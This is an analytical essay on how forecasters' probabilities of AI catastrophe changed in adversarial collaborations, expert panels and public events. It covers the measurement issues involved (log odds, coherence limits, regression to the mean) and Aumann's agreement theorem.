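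One participant began at 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. On a call, they guessed that there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. A coherent forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so anyone who expects their forecast to rise should raise it now. The participant saw this and multiplied the forecast by ten, so the exchange did change their forecast, but through a point about consistency that has nothing to do with AI. They later multiplied it by ten again, admitting that there was "very little in the way of logic" behind the second change. The institute's table labels that change a decrease, but the numbers went up.

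Among those who lowered their forecasts, one halved theirs because they had been rounding up out of caution, and another matched theirs to calculations they had made for a different question. A third cut theirs without explanation, then doubled it to 0.02% because most other people were higher, citing the "wisdom of the crowds". The skeptic who started at 3% raised their estimate after a discussion about instrumental convergence. After the project formally ended, they lowered it to 2% because they had decided that regulation would restrict open-source work and cause the technology to stagnate. Some of the concerned participants became less worried for a similar reason, the prospect of regulation.

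### Deaths of more than 60% of humanity

Some skeptics might have given low forecasts only because extinction is so hard to bring about. To check, the organizers asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 60% of humans within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%.

The two groups were closer by ratio than they had been on existential catastrophe at the start of the project, with the concerned median 32 times the skeptics' instead of 250 times. In percentage points, though, the gap was wider, at 31 points instead of about 25. The skeptics' estimate was eight to ten times higher than for existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors evidently mattered more to them than to the concerned group. One concerned forecaster expected that an AI misaligned enough to kill 60% of humanity would very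 likely have no particular reason to spare the rest.

The 1% also covers more than rogue AI. Blake, who gave 1.5%, had in mind a terrorist using AI to design a virus, or AI upsetting the balance of power and leading to nuclear war. Blake thought that over 77 years AI would become so entangled with everything else that it would probably play a major part in any disaster other than an asteroid strike. Another skeptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of such an event, because both were far too high.

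### Four hypotheses and the study's limits

Rosenberg and colleagues set out four possible explanations for the disagreement:

- The two sides had not engaged enough with each other, or did not understand each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen with AI by 2030.
- They expected different things over the longer term, up to 2100 and beyond.
- They had deeper differences in worldview, which affect subjects other than AI.

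The study gave little support to the first two explanations and more to the others. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against the first explanation "moderate" in their summary but "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, given how few people took part and what the organizers had to compare them with.

The exercise had no comparison group. The organizers could have asked another 11 people worried about AI for forecasts in April and again at the end of May, with no discussion in between. If those forecasts had also fallen by about five points, the news would explain the concerned group's whole change. If they had stayed the same, the exchange would deserve more credit than the participants gave it. Without that comparison, the only evidence is the reasons participants wrote down, and people don't always know why they changed their minds. The organizers also didn't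 run the same exercise on another divisive subject, so nobody can say whether views on AI are unusually resistant to discussion.

The organizers chose participants who disagreed strongly, so the initial gap between the camps partly reflects recruitment, and we can infer little from it about AI researchers or superforecasters in general. They also chose people for being cooperative, which should have made them more likely to update. Opinions within each camp varied so much that Rosenberg and colleagues think they were probably measuring many views of AI risk rather than two.

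Some of the answers were also unstable. One candidate question asked about two successive AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. When concerned participants had about ten minutes, their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%. After about an hour's thought on a version with only minor clarifications, it was 17%, lower than most of their starting estimates. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. A five-point change in the group's median over two months looks small compared with this variation.

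## How to measure movement when probabilities are very small

During the 2023 collaboration, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap between them shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9. In log odds, the scale on which equal evidence moves everyone by the same amount, it shrank by only about 8%. Both figures are correct, but either one alone gives a misleading idea of how far the two sides converged.

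### Four ways to compare two medians

The log odds of a probability $p$ are

$$L(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In log odds, the two medians started at −1.099 and −6.907, 5.81 apart, and ended at −1.386 and −6.724, 5.34 apart. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's odds by the likelihood ratio, so in log odds it adds the logarithm of that ratio. The distance between two people therefore measures how much evidence it would take to move one to the other's position. The starting distance of 5.81 is the natural logarithm of 333, the likelihood ratio that would move someone from 0.1% to 25%.

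| Measure of the gap | Start | End | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Ratio of the probabilities | 250 | 167 | 33% |
| Ratio of the odds | 333 | 208 | 38% |
| Difference in log odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% |

The two ratios make the convergence look largest, but full agreement is a ratio of 1, not 0. Getting from 333 to 1 takes more than eight halvings, and the participants completed about two-thirds of one halving.

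The percentage-point gap can also mislead by shrinking when neither side has influenced the other. Suppose both groups had only updated on the same good news, with a likelihood ratio of 3/4. The concerned median would have gone from 25% to 20% and the skeptics' from 0.1% to 0.075%. The gap in percentage points would have closed by 20%, as it actually did, while the gap in log odds would have stayed the same. This is a realistic possibility, since three concerned participants said they had responded to news about policy.

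Percentage points are still the better scale for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected losses are proportional to probability. A government making that decision should care much more about a fall from 25% to 20% than about a rise from 0.10% to 0.12%. Log odds are better for measuring how strongly people responded to what they heard. On that scale, the skeptics' rise accounts for almost 40% of the convergence, compared with less than 1% in percentage points.

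The weakness of log odds is that they magnify differences among very small numbers. The skeptic who twice multiplied a tiny forecast by ten moved by 4.6 in log odds, almost four times as far as the concerned participant who went from 60% to 30%. Leaving out the skeptic who was correcting a typo, the other ten raised their log odds by an average of 0.37. If we also leave out the skeptic who moved by 4.6, the remaining nine lowered theirs slightly, by an average of 0.10.

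The typo is an even more extreme case. The table of forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues published shows it as a thousandfold increase, though the participant's note describes a tenfold error. A thousandfold increase is 6.9 in log odds, more than the distance between the two groups' medians. An answer of exactly zero is worse because its log odds are minus infinity, so analysts have to drop it or replace it with a number they choose.

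### How far a forecaster can expect to move

The scale also determines how much movement it is reasonable to demand. Imagine a forecaster who will soon learn whether some event $E$ has happened. The rules of probability require that

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

The right side is the average of her two possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. So her expected future probability equals her present one, and this holds however many things she might learn. This rule led one skeptic to raise a forecast tenfold after a video call.

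The rule also limits the chance she can give to a large increase. Suppose she is at 0.1% and gives a 10% chance to reaching 1%. Those futures contribute 10% of 1%, or 0.1%, which equals her whole present probability, so she would have to be at zero in all other futures. If she gave more than a 10% chance to reaching 1%, she would need negative probabilities elsewhere. In general, someone at $p$ can give a chance of at most $p/q$ to ever reaching a higher probability $q$.

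There is no comparable obstacle to a large decrease from 25%. A concerned participant could coherently assign up to a 77% chance to falling to 2.5%, if they expected to become certain of catastrophe in all other cases.

The organizers checked for this sort of consistency and asked people to revise answers to the crux questions that implied a negative probability elsewhere. They discarded 13 of 647 sets of forecasts. Six were still inconsistent, and seven implied that catastrophe would be impossible or certain if the crux did not happen, which the organizers took to be mistakes.

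A second limit concerns the average size of a change, whether up or down. The forecaster would expect to move furthest if she were about to learn the truth. With probability $p$ she would go to 1, a move of $1-p$, and with probability $1-p$ she would go to 0, a move of $p$. Her expected absolute change would then be

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

Weaker evidence can't produce a larger average movement. For any future probability $x$ between 0 and 1, the distance $|x-p|$ is at most $x(1-p)+(1-x)p$, the straight line joining its values at 0 and 1. Since $x$ must average $p$, averaging both sides gives $2p(1-p)$ again as the limit. The limit is 0.2 percentage points for someone at 0.1%, and 37.5 points for someone at 25%.

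The concerned participants therefore had almost 190 times as much room to move, in percentage points, as the skeptics did. Relative to that room, the two medians moved by similar amounts. The skeptics' median moved 0.02 points, about 10% of its limit, and the concerned group's moved five points, about 13% of its limit. The raw figures alone are not a fair basis for calling the skeptics more stubborn.

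A skeptic might put the risk at 0.1%, give the METR finding about self-copying AI a 1% chance, and expect to raise their estimate to 1% if it happens. To be coherent, they should lower their estimate to about 0.091% if it does not. Such a skeptic will become very slightly less worried 99 times out of 100, and a study of one of those 99 cases will record almost no change.

However, these limits are a weaker excuse for not updating than they may seem. They apply to how much a forecaster should expect to move, and surprising evidence can still justify a huge change. If METR reported that finding tomorrow, a skeptic who stayed at 0.1% would be ignoring their own earlier judgment about what it meant. The limits also depend on the forecaster's own probabilities. A concerned participant at 25%, who assumes that the skeptics would recognize the truth if they learned it, expects them to rise by about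 25 points on average. The limits also don't show that 0.1% was a sensible place to start.

### Other things that look like movement, or hide it

Group medians hide a lot of individual movement. In 2023, the ten skeptics other than the one with the typo typically raised or lowered their odds by a factor of about 1.7. For the concerned group, the factor was about 1.2, because five of the 11 didn't move. The skeptics' larger changes largely canceled each other out.

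Regression toward the mean can produce convergence without any persuasion. Suppose a stated forecast combines a settled view with a passing error caused by mood, wording or haste. People who give the most extreme answers will tend to be those whose errors pushed them in that direction, and their errors will probably be smaller the next time they answer. If answers in log odds on two occasions have a correlation of 0.92, groups chosen from the two ends of the first set will be about 8% closer together the second time, which equals the entire log-odds convergence of the 2023 collaboration.

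Taking a fresh baseline after recruitment gave the organizers partial protection against regression to the mean. Some regression had probably happened by then, since two skeptics chosen for forecasts below 1% began the collaboration above 1%, though on a somewhat broader question. Regression may have continued within the groups afterwards, since the two highest forecasts in the concerned group fell and the lowest forecast among the intended skeptics rose. However, the lowest forecast in the concerned group also fell, away from the middle.

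Dropout can change the median even if no one changes their forecast. If five experts are at 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and the two most worried leave, the median falls from 5% to 3%. This could have seriously distorted the results of the tournament, which lost far more experts than superforecasters. Comparing the first and last answers of people who stayed avoids this problem, but those people may be unusually patient or interested in the subject.

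Rounding hides small updates, especially at low probabilities. Someone who thinks in round numbers may see 0.2% as the next step up from 0.1%, which doubles the odds. If they round to whichever figure is closer in log odds, evidence with a likelihood ratio of less than about 1.4 won't change their forecast. People also round up on purpose. The skeptic who halved a forecast of 0.2% had worked through a series of questions by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and reached an answer about a hundred times lower than 0.2%. They submitted a much higher forecast, partly because they disliked going near 0% and thought it wrong to use so many digits.

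### Stating a probability below 1%

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes two opposite errors people make about very unlikely events. They usually treat such an event as impossible, but when asked to think about it, they give it too much weight. If so, an exchange could raise a skeptic's forecast simply by making them think about extinction for eight weeks, whatever the quality of the arguments.

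Experts have similar difficulties with rare events they know well. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a medical project in which researchers asked specialists to mark probabilities on a line labeled 0, 0.5 and 1. The specialists felt that the line gave them little guidance, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. The researchers then asked them to imagine 100 patients with esophageal cancer and certain other characteristics, but the disease is so uncommon in the Netherlands that the specialists found this nearly impossible. Imagining 1,000 civilizations that build advanced AI is surely harder.

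For probabilities below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends stating the expected number of cases out of a fixed total, such as 3 in 10,000, to avoid decimals. It warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, because readers may think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500 since 700 is the larger number. Giving the same figure in several formats also helps.

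In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, the difference between the percentage and odds formats was 13.6 in log odds, more than twice the distance between the skeptical and concerned medians. The odds version also included examples of very unlikely events, so the format may not be the whole cause. Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about whether the format or the examples mattered more. One thought that 0.1% feels low and "1 in a thousand" feels high, while another suspected the examples and proposed repeating the survey with more ordinary ones, such as the lifetime risk of dying in a car accident.

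If forecasters share even a little of this sensitivity, researchers should not compare people's answers in percentages before an exchange with their answers in odds afterwards. In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed giving participants practice with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, and using answer formats that let them reliably express differences between such small probabilities.

### A yardstick from experiments on advice

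Even an accurate measurement of movement needs something to compare it with. Psychologists who study advice ask people for an estimate, show them someone else's, and let them revise. They then calculate

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). In meta-analyses, the average weight is between 0.3 and 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 that equally informed people should often give.

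If each group's 2023 median counts as advice to the other, and movement is measured in percentage points, the concerned participants gave the skeptics' median a weight of 0.20, and the skeptics gave the concerned participants' median a weight of 0.0008. Measured in log odds, the weights were 0.05 and 0.03. If both groups had applied a typical weight of 0.35 in log odds, the concerned group's median would have ended at about 4.2% and the skeptics' at about 0.76%.

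By this measure there was very little movement, but the comparison is rough. Questions in laboratory studies are usually about things on which people have no settled opinion, such as the date of a historical event. Many of the people in the collaboration had thought about AI for years and already knew that others disagreed, so they may have taken the other side's opinion into account before giving their first forecast. The formula also attributes any movement toward the advice to the advice, even if news caused it. When people move away from advice, the weight is negative, and researchers often count it as zero. Doing that here would make the skeptics' fluctuations look like a modest response to the concerned group, because the rises would count and the falls would not.

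*A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes experiments by Dilek Önkal and colleagues in which people gave more weight to advice from a forecaster who had proved accurate in their own experience. An adviser's high status alone did not increase that weight, but low status reduced it. One might therefore expect experts to defer to superforecasters somewhat more than superforecasters defer to experts. The 2023 weights fit this expectation, but the difference in log odds is too small to mean much.

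### Whether the numbers mean anything

All of this assumes that a stated probability of extinction is informative. The economist Tim Harford (2026) doubts this in *The problem with P(doom)*. He credits Philip Tetlock, a co-founder of the institute, with making forecasters accountable by getting them to define an event, set a deadline and wait. But Harford says waiting is of little use when the event is everyone's death. He also notes that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, such as making conversation or getting attention. Even an accurate forecast may not help. In one of his examples, a mainframe manufacturer carefully forecast the demand for computing power but gave no serious thought to whether mainframes would still supply it.

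Others have made the objection more technically. *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (National Academies, 2022) records a workshop at which the information theorist Alon Orlitsky argued that one cannot predict an event such as nuclear war, which either happens or does not. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) argues that expert judgment fails to reflect extreme risks, and that the probability of crossing a threshold is a poor guide to how bad things could get beyond it. According to *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), the evidence that forecasters are useful covers events with probabilities of roughly 5% to 95%. Every skeptic's forecast in 2023 was below that range.

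Forecasters reply that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgment about the risk. A government that spends nothing on preventing AI catastrophe is acting as if the probability were negligible, or as if nothing could be done. Describing risk only in words also hides disagreements. One skeptic in the collaboration called a 1% risk high, and a concerned participant at 25% would have called their own figure high too, so without numbers the two might have thought they agreed. Karger told Rodriguez that disagreements in policy debates are much harder to discuss without a reference set of probabilities.

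Researchers also try to connect the distant question to ones they can check. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast losses from AI ranging from a thousand deaths to a tenth of the world's population. Those systems put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 at under 5%. The smaller disasters are observable and may provide evidence about the larger ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* applies the same idea to the tournament's short-run questions, but we can't yet use those scores to judge whether 0.1% or 25% is closer to the truth.

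The objection seems strong against treating 0.12% as a measurement, but it is weaker against comparing the same person's answers to the same question at different times. A thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high can still show that a room is getting warmer. The comparison works only if the error stays the same, which researchers can check by asking people twice before the exchange starts.

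### What a good measurement would report

A better study would take two baselines a few weeks apart to measure how much forecasts drift without any exchange, including through regression toward the mean. It would publish every participant's first and last forecasts, both as percentages and as log odds, along with their reasons, as the 2023 study did for percentages. It would report separately on participants who dropped out. Half the participants, chosen at random, would answer in percentages and the other half as chances in a million, and everyone would keep the same format throughout.

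The most important addition would be a control group that sees none of the arguments, which the 2023 study lacked. The effect of the exchange is then the change among those who took part minus the change in the control group. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* used a similar control in an experiment where everyone forecast geopolitical events using historical charts, but only one group also saw a machine's predictions. A third group in an AI risk study could see the other side's probabilities without the arguments, which would separate persuasion by the arguments from deference to a number.

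Such a study would need more people. The concerned participants' log odds fell by 0.27 on average in 2023, with a standard deviation of 0.38. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the organizers would need about 30 people per group. If news caused half of the fall, they would need about 120 in each group.

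## Where beliefs about AI have moved

Superforecasters changed their minds about AI more than experts did in the nine months to May 2026, without taking part in a structured exchange. This finding comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its monthly surveys include AI scientists, people in the industry, economists, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public.

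### The same question nine months apart

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the dates AI researchers give for human-level AI in surveys have been getting earlier for about a decade. But different people answer each survey, so the average can change even if nobody's opinion does. Changing definitions also make surveys hard to compare, as the tournament's conflicting answers about "advanced AI" and AGI showed. LEAP avoids both problems when it asks the same people an identical question twice.

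The repeated question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists assigned a probability to each level that AI might reach by 2040, which gives each person an expected level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the average expected levels for people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

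| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups' estimates rose, but the superforecasters' rose more. In summer 2025, superforecasters' most common top choice was "technology of the decade". By spring 2026 it was "technology of the century", the top choice of 43% of them.

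Most individuals moved little, though. About 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. If those shares apply to the 264, roughly 40 people made a large move up and 29 a large move down. Tossing a coin 69 times would give a split at least that uneven more than a fifth of the time. The change in the averages is therefore better evidence than the count of large moves, though the averages are given without a margin of error.

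The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't say what caused the shift. News about AI is the obvious candidate, as it was for the concerned participants who credited policy news in 2023. Superforecasters also had larger errors to correct. In the 2022 tournament, their median date for AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was ten years too late, and the experts' was five years too late, as AI systems reached it in 2025. However, the panel's superforecasters may not be the same people who took part in the tournament. The influence of events is also an inference, because panelists could have read the institute's published summaries of one another's reasons between surveys.

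On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. Forecasters get quick feedback on questions like this. The median forecasts for the longest task AI could complete at that success rate at the end of 2026 were between three and four hours, and METR measured a model at just over three hours while the survey was still open.

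A higher level on Silver's scale does not mean greater fear of AI. Agriculture, for example, was good for a great many people, and about 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts. Superforecasters on the panel revised their views of how much AI will matter, which is quite different from the question of AI risk, on which the 2022 and 2023 groups were stuck.

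### The panel's estimates of AI catastrophe

LEAP did ask about AI catastrophe in its next survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its definition, AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, was almost the same as the tournament's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecasts for two scenarios. If progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the probabilities for those years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

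These figures are hard to compare with the 0.35%, 5% and 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022, because both the questions and the respondents differ. The 2022 experts did not have to assume anything about the speed of progress, so each answer averaged over all the futures that person thought possible. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, while the tournament's organizers looked for people who had studied existential risk. Taken at face value, the figures for 2100 would mean that today's experts are less worried when they assume very rapid progress than the 2022 experts were without that assumption. The change in who is answering seems at least as likely an explanation as a change of mind.

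This group's forecasts depend heavily on the speed of progress. Its median odds for 2100 are about 5.4 times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the increase as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

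Superforecasters thought those smaller disasters slightly more likely than experts did. Their median probability that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The institute's summary doesn't include a superforecaster median for AI catastrophe, so we can't tell whether the roughly sixfold gap between experts and superforecasters in 2022 has closed.

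### Three rounds of ratings among AI risk experts

A Delphi study is the standard way to let experts influence each other without meeting. Participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, see how the group answered, and may revise their answers over several rounds. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review found 13 such studies on the future of AI between 2014 and 2024.

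Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them finished all three. The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI pursuing goals of its own, and in most of the survey each person rated only the risks they knew about. They used five-point scales to judge how vulnerable various groups and industries were to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. For severity, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In later rounds they saw charts of everyone's answers and the comments behind them, with summaries.

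Saeri and colleagues report how closely the experts agreed at the end but not at the start, so their results don't show how far the ratings converged. They counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it, though a supplement gives the second threshold as 50%. Of the pairings of a group and a risk with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met the standard, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

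That difference may be weak evidence of persuasion. The experts could have agreed from the beginning that members of the public are extremely vulnerable to certain risks. When a panel splits between "minimally" and "highly" vulnerable, its median can easily be "moderately", so a middling median sometimes results from disagreement. Dropout could also have raised agreement if the 58 people who left held unusual views. The data are public, so someone could compare answers across rounds for the people who finished.

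The survey also made it easy for experts to keep their earlier answers. It filled them in automatically to save effort, so an expert who had nothing to add could leave them alone. Experts who did engage sometimes argued back. Other commenters had said that bias comes from data and training choices, and one expert called this a "hand-waving argument" and compared AI to a knife, whose maker we don't blame for stabbings. Another was surprised that so few people shared their worry about toxic content in entertainment. These comments suggest that people read the reasons they were shown but often responded by rebutting them.

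Disagreement about severity was greatest over catastrophic outcomes. Median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", but experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, particularly for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and other risks without a historical record. The threshold for catastrophe, for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, was far lower than in the tournament, yet the experts disagreed about much the same thing as the tournament's participants had. Saeri and colleagues write that the method exposes such disagreements but does not resolve them, and they propose adversarial collaboration as something that might, though the 2023 results make that look optimistic.

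### An hour of argument at Harvard

Arguments do seem to move people who haven't heard them before. The best evidence comes from a Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and others, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares wrote the study of the event together, so Soares was helping to measure the effect of his own talk.

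*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a survey that 89 of about 180 attendees completed both before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely without interference. The paper breaks down the changes in their answers by how much they said they already knew.

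| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject.) The bottom row rests on two people who lowered their estimates, too few to show that experts became less worried. The decline in upward movement from row to row is much better supported.

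Familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the talk. If well-informed people had little reason to respond to the talk because they had already updated on its arguments, as Bayes' rule suggests, they should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Perhaps the newcomers who chose to attend were already unusually worried for their level of knowledge. Informed people may also have heard good replies along with the arguments, or the effect of a persuasive talk may fade. The study can't detect fading because the second survey came straight after the event.

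Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the objections, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. This could explain why two people lowered their estimates. They also acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to give higher estimates after hearing a talk on the danger. Newcomers probably felt that pressure more because they had no settled opinion to defend. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, after about an hour of discussion.

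In log odds, beliefs moved no more at Harvard than in 2023. The average estimate across all 89 people at Harvard rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. In 2023, the concerned participants lowered their odds by about the same factor on average over eight weeks. The Harvard change looks large partly because people started near 50%, where a given amount of evidence produces the biggest change in percentage points. A skeptic who started at 0.1% and moved by the same factor would have ended at 0.13%.

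A pilot study by Noah C. Wilson also found lay readers easy to influence. After reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Concern is a less precise measure than probability, and readers lose nothing by reporting more of it.

### Scientists who tested their disagreements

In some fields, people with settled views can test them by experiment. Calvin Isch, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark contacted 87 scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, on subjects ranging from regret to consciousness, and 29 of them responded, representing 13 projects. Based on the percentages in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, roughly ten described some updating, seven described none and twelve said it was complicated.

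Some of the updates were on quite specific points. One scholar's team found that a choice in their data analysis partly explained their disagreement with an existing model. A joint analysis settled that question, which argument alone might never have done. Those who hadn't updated mostly said that the results had supported their views or had been inconclusive.

Nobody said that the results favored the other side. Scholars who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponent had moved toward them, and five thought their opponent had not moved enough. These accounts of the projects can all be accurate only if the sample left out scholars whose side had lost, which is possible because no one who had abandoned a collaboration replied. An arbiter of several projects said that they had never seen anybody change their mind entirely, but that the results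 hadn't warranted it because both sides had usually been exaggerating beforehand.

### Who moved, and through what

| People | Question | What they encountered | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP superforecasters and experts | How much AI will matter by 2040 | Nine months of events | Up, superforecasters by about twice as much |
| Delphi experts | Severity of 24 AI risks, and who is exposed or responsible | Peers' ratings and reasons | Unknown, with wide final disagreement on catastrophe |
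| Harvard newcomers | Whether AI will cause extinction or disempowerment | A talk and discussion | Up by 12 points on average |
| Harvard's self-described experts | The same | The same | Eight of ten unchanged |
| Scholars in other sciences | Their own theories | Results of joint studies | About a third updated, none conceding defeat |

The first row counts against the explanation that superforecasters are stubborn by temperament, since they revised more than experts did when events gave them reason to. The Harvard rows suggest that the arguments a person has already heard matter, because the same hour had different effects on people who began with similar estimates. Both findings are consistent with what happened in 2023, when the participants already held considered views and the event under discussion was up to 77 years away.

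But the rows differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. The people who changed their views after events were answering a question about AI's importance, and those who changed their views after hearing arguments were mostly not specialists. No study has yet asked comparable people the same question after giving some of them news, others their peers' ratings and others an argument. LEAP could provide part of the answer with little extra work by repeating its catastrophe question and publishing the superforecasters' medians. If the superforecasters keep raising their estimates of AI's importance while their estimates of catastrophe stay flat, the obstacle lies somewhere between expecting powerful AI and expecting it to kill people.

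## What agreement theorems prove and what they assume

Economists have proved that, under certain conditions, a long discussion between informed opponents can't end in disagreement. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) established the founding result: if two people share a prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end. The two people need not have seen the same evidence, or even know what the other has seen.

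This theorem is a large part of why the exchanges on AI risk look puzzling. Its short proof shows which conditions are essential.

### The theorem and its proof

Let $\Omega$ be a finite set of possible states of the world, of which exactly one is true. Both people assign the same prior probability $\pi$ to these states, and every state has some chance of being true. What a person knows takes the form of a partition, a division of $\Omega$ into cells that don't overlap. She learns which cell contains the true state but can't tell apart the states inside it. If the true state is $\omega$ and person $i$'s cell is $P_i(\omega)$, her probability for an event $A$ is

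$$q_i(\omega) = \frac{\pi(A \cap P_i(\omega))}{\pi(P_i(\omega))}$$

This is her posterior, the probability she holds after taking in what she knows.

Partitions also give common knowledge a precise meaning. Person 1 can't rule out any state in her cell, so she can't rule out any of person 2's cells that overlap it. In one of those cells, person 2 might in turn be unable to rule out other cells of person 1. $M$ is the set of states we get by starting with person 1's cell and adding overlapping cells of either person until there are no new states to add. A fact is common knowledge when it holds in every state in $M$.

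Now suppose it is common knowledge that person 1's posterior is $a$ and person 2's is $b$. Then person 1's posterior is $a$ in every one of her cells inside $M$, so each such cell $C$ satisfies $\pi(A \cap C) = a\,\pi(C)$. Her cells fill $M$ exactly, and adding them up gives

$$\pi(A \cap M) = a\,\pi(M)$$

The same sum over person 2's cells gives $\pi(A \cap M) = b\,\pi(M)$. Since $\pi(M)$ is greater than zero, $a = b$.

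Here $a$ is the probability person 1 would give if she knew only that the true state was somewhere in $M$, and $b$ is the probability person 2 would give with the same information. Two people with the same prior and the same information must give the same probability, so $a = b$.

If the two people have different priors, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the same sums give $a = \pi_1(A \mid M)$ and $b = \pi_2(A \mid M)$, which need not be equal. So once their opinions are common knowledge, any remaining gap comes entirely from their different priors, not from private information.

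### Reaching agreement by stating numbers

Aumann's theorem applies only once opinions have become common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that conversation can get people there. If two people with a common prior and finite partitions take turns announcing their probabilities, and each updates on what the other announces, they reach the same number after finitely many steps. (The two economists later recalled that neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe Aumann's paper at first.)

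For example, suppose there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and the event in question is that the true state is 3 or 4. Anna can tell only which of the groups {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state. Ben can tell only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. The true state is 1, so the event is false, but neither Anna nor Ben knows that it is false.

| Step | Speaker | Announcement | States this rules out for everyone | States left |
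|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | Ben | 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
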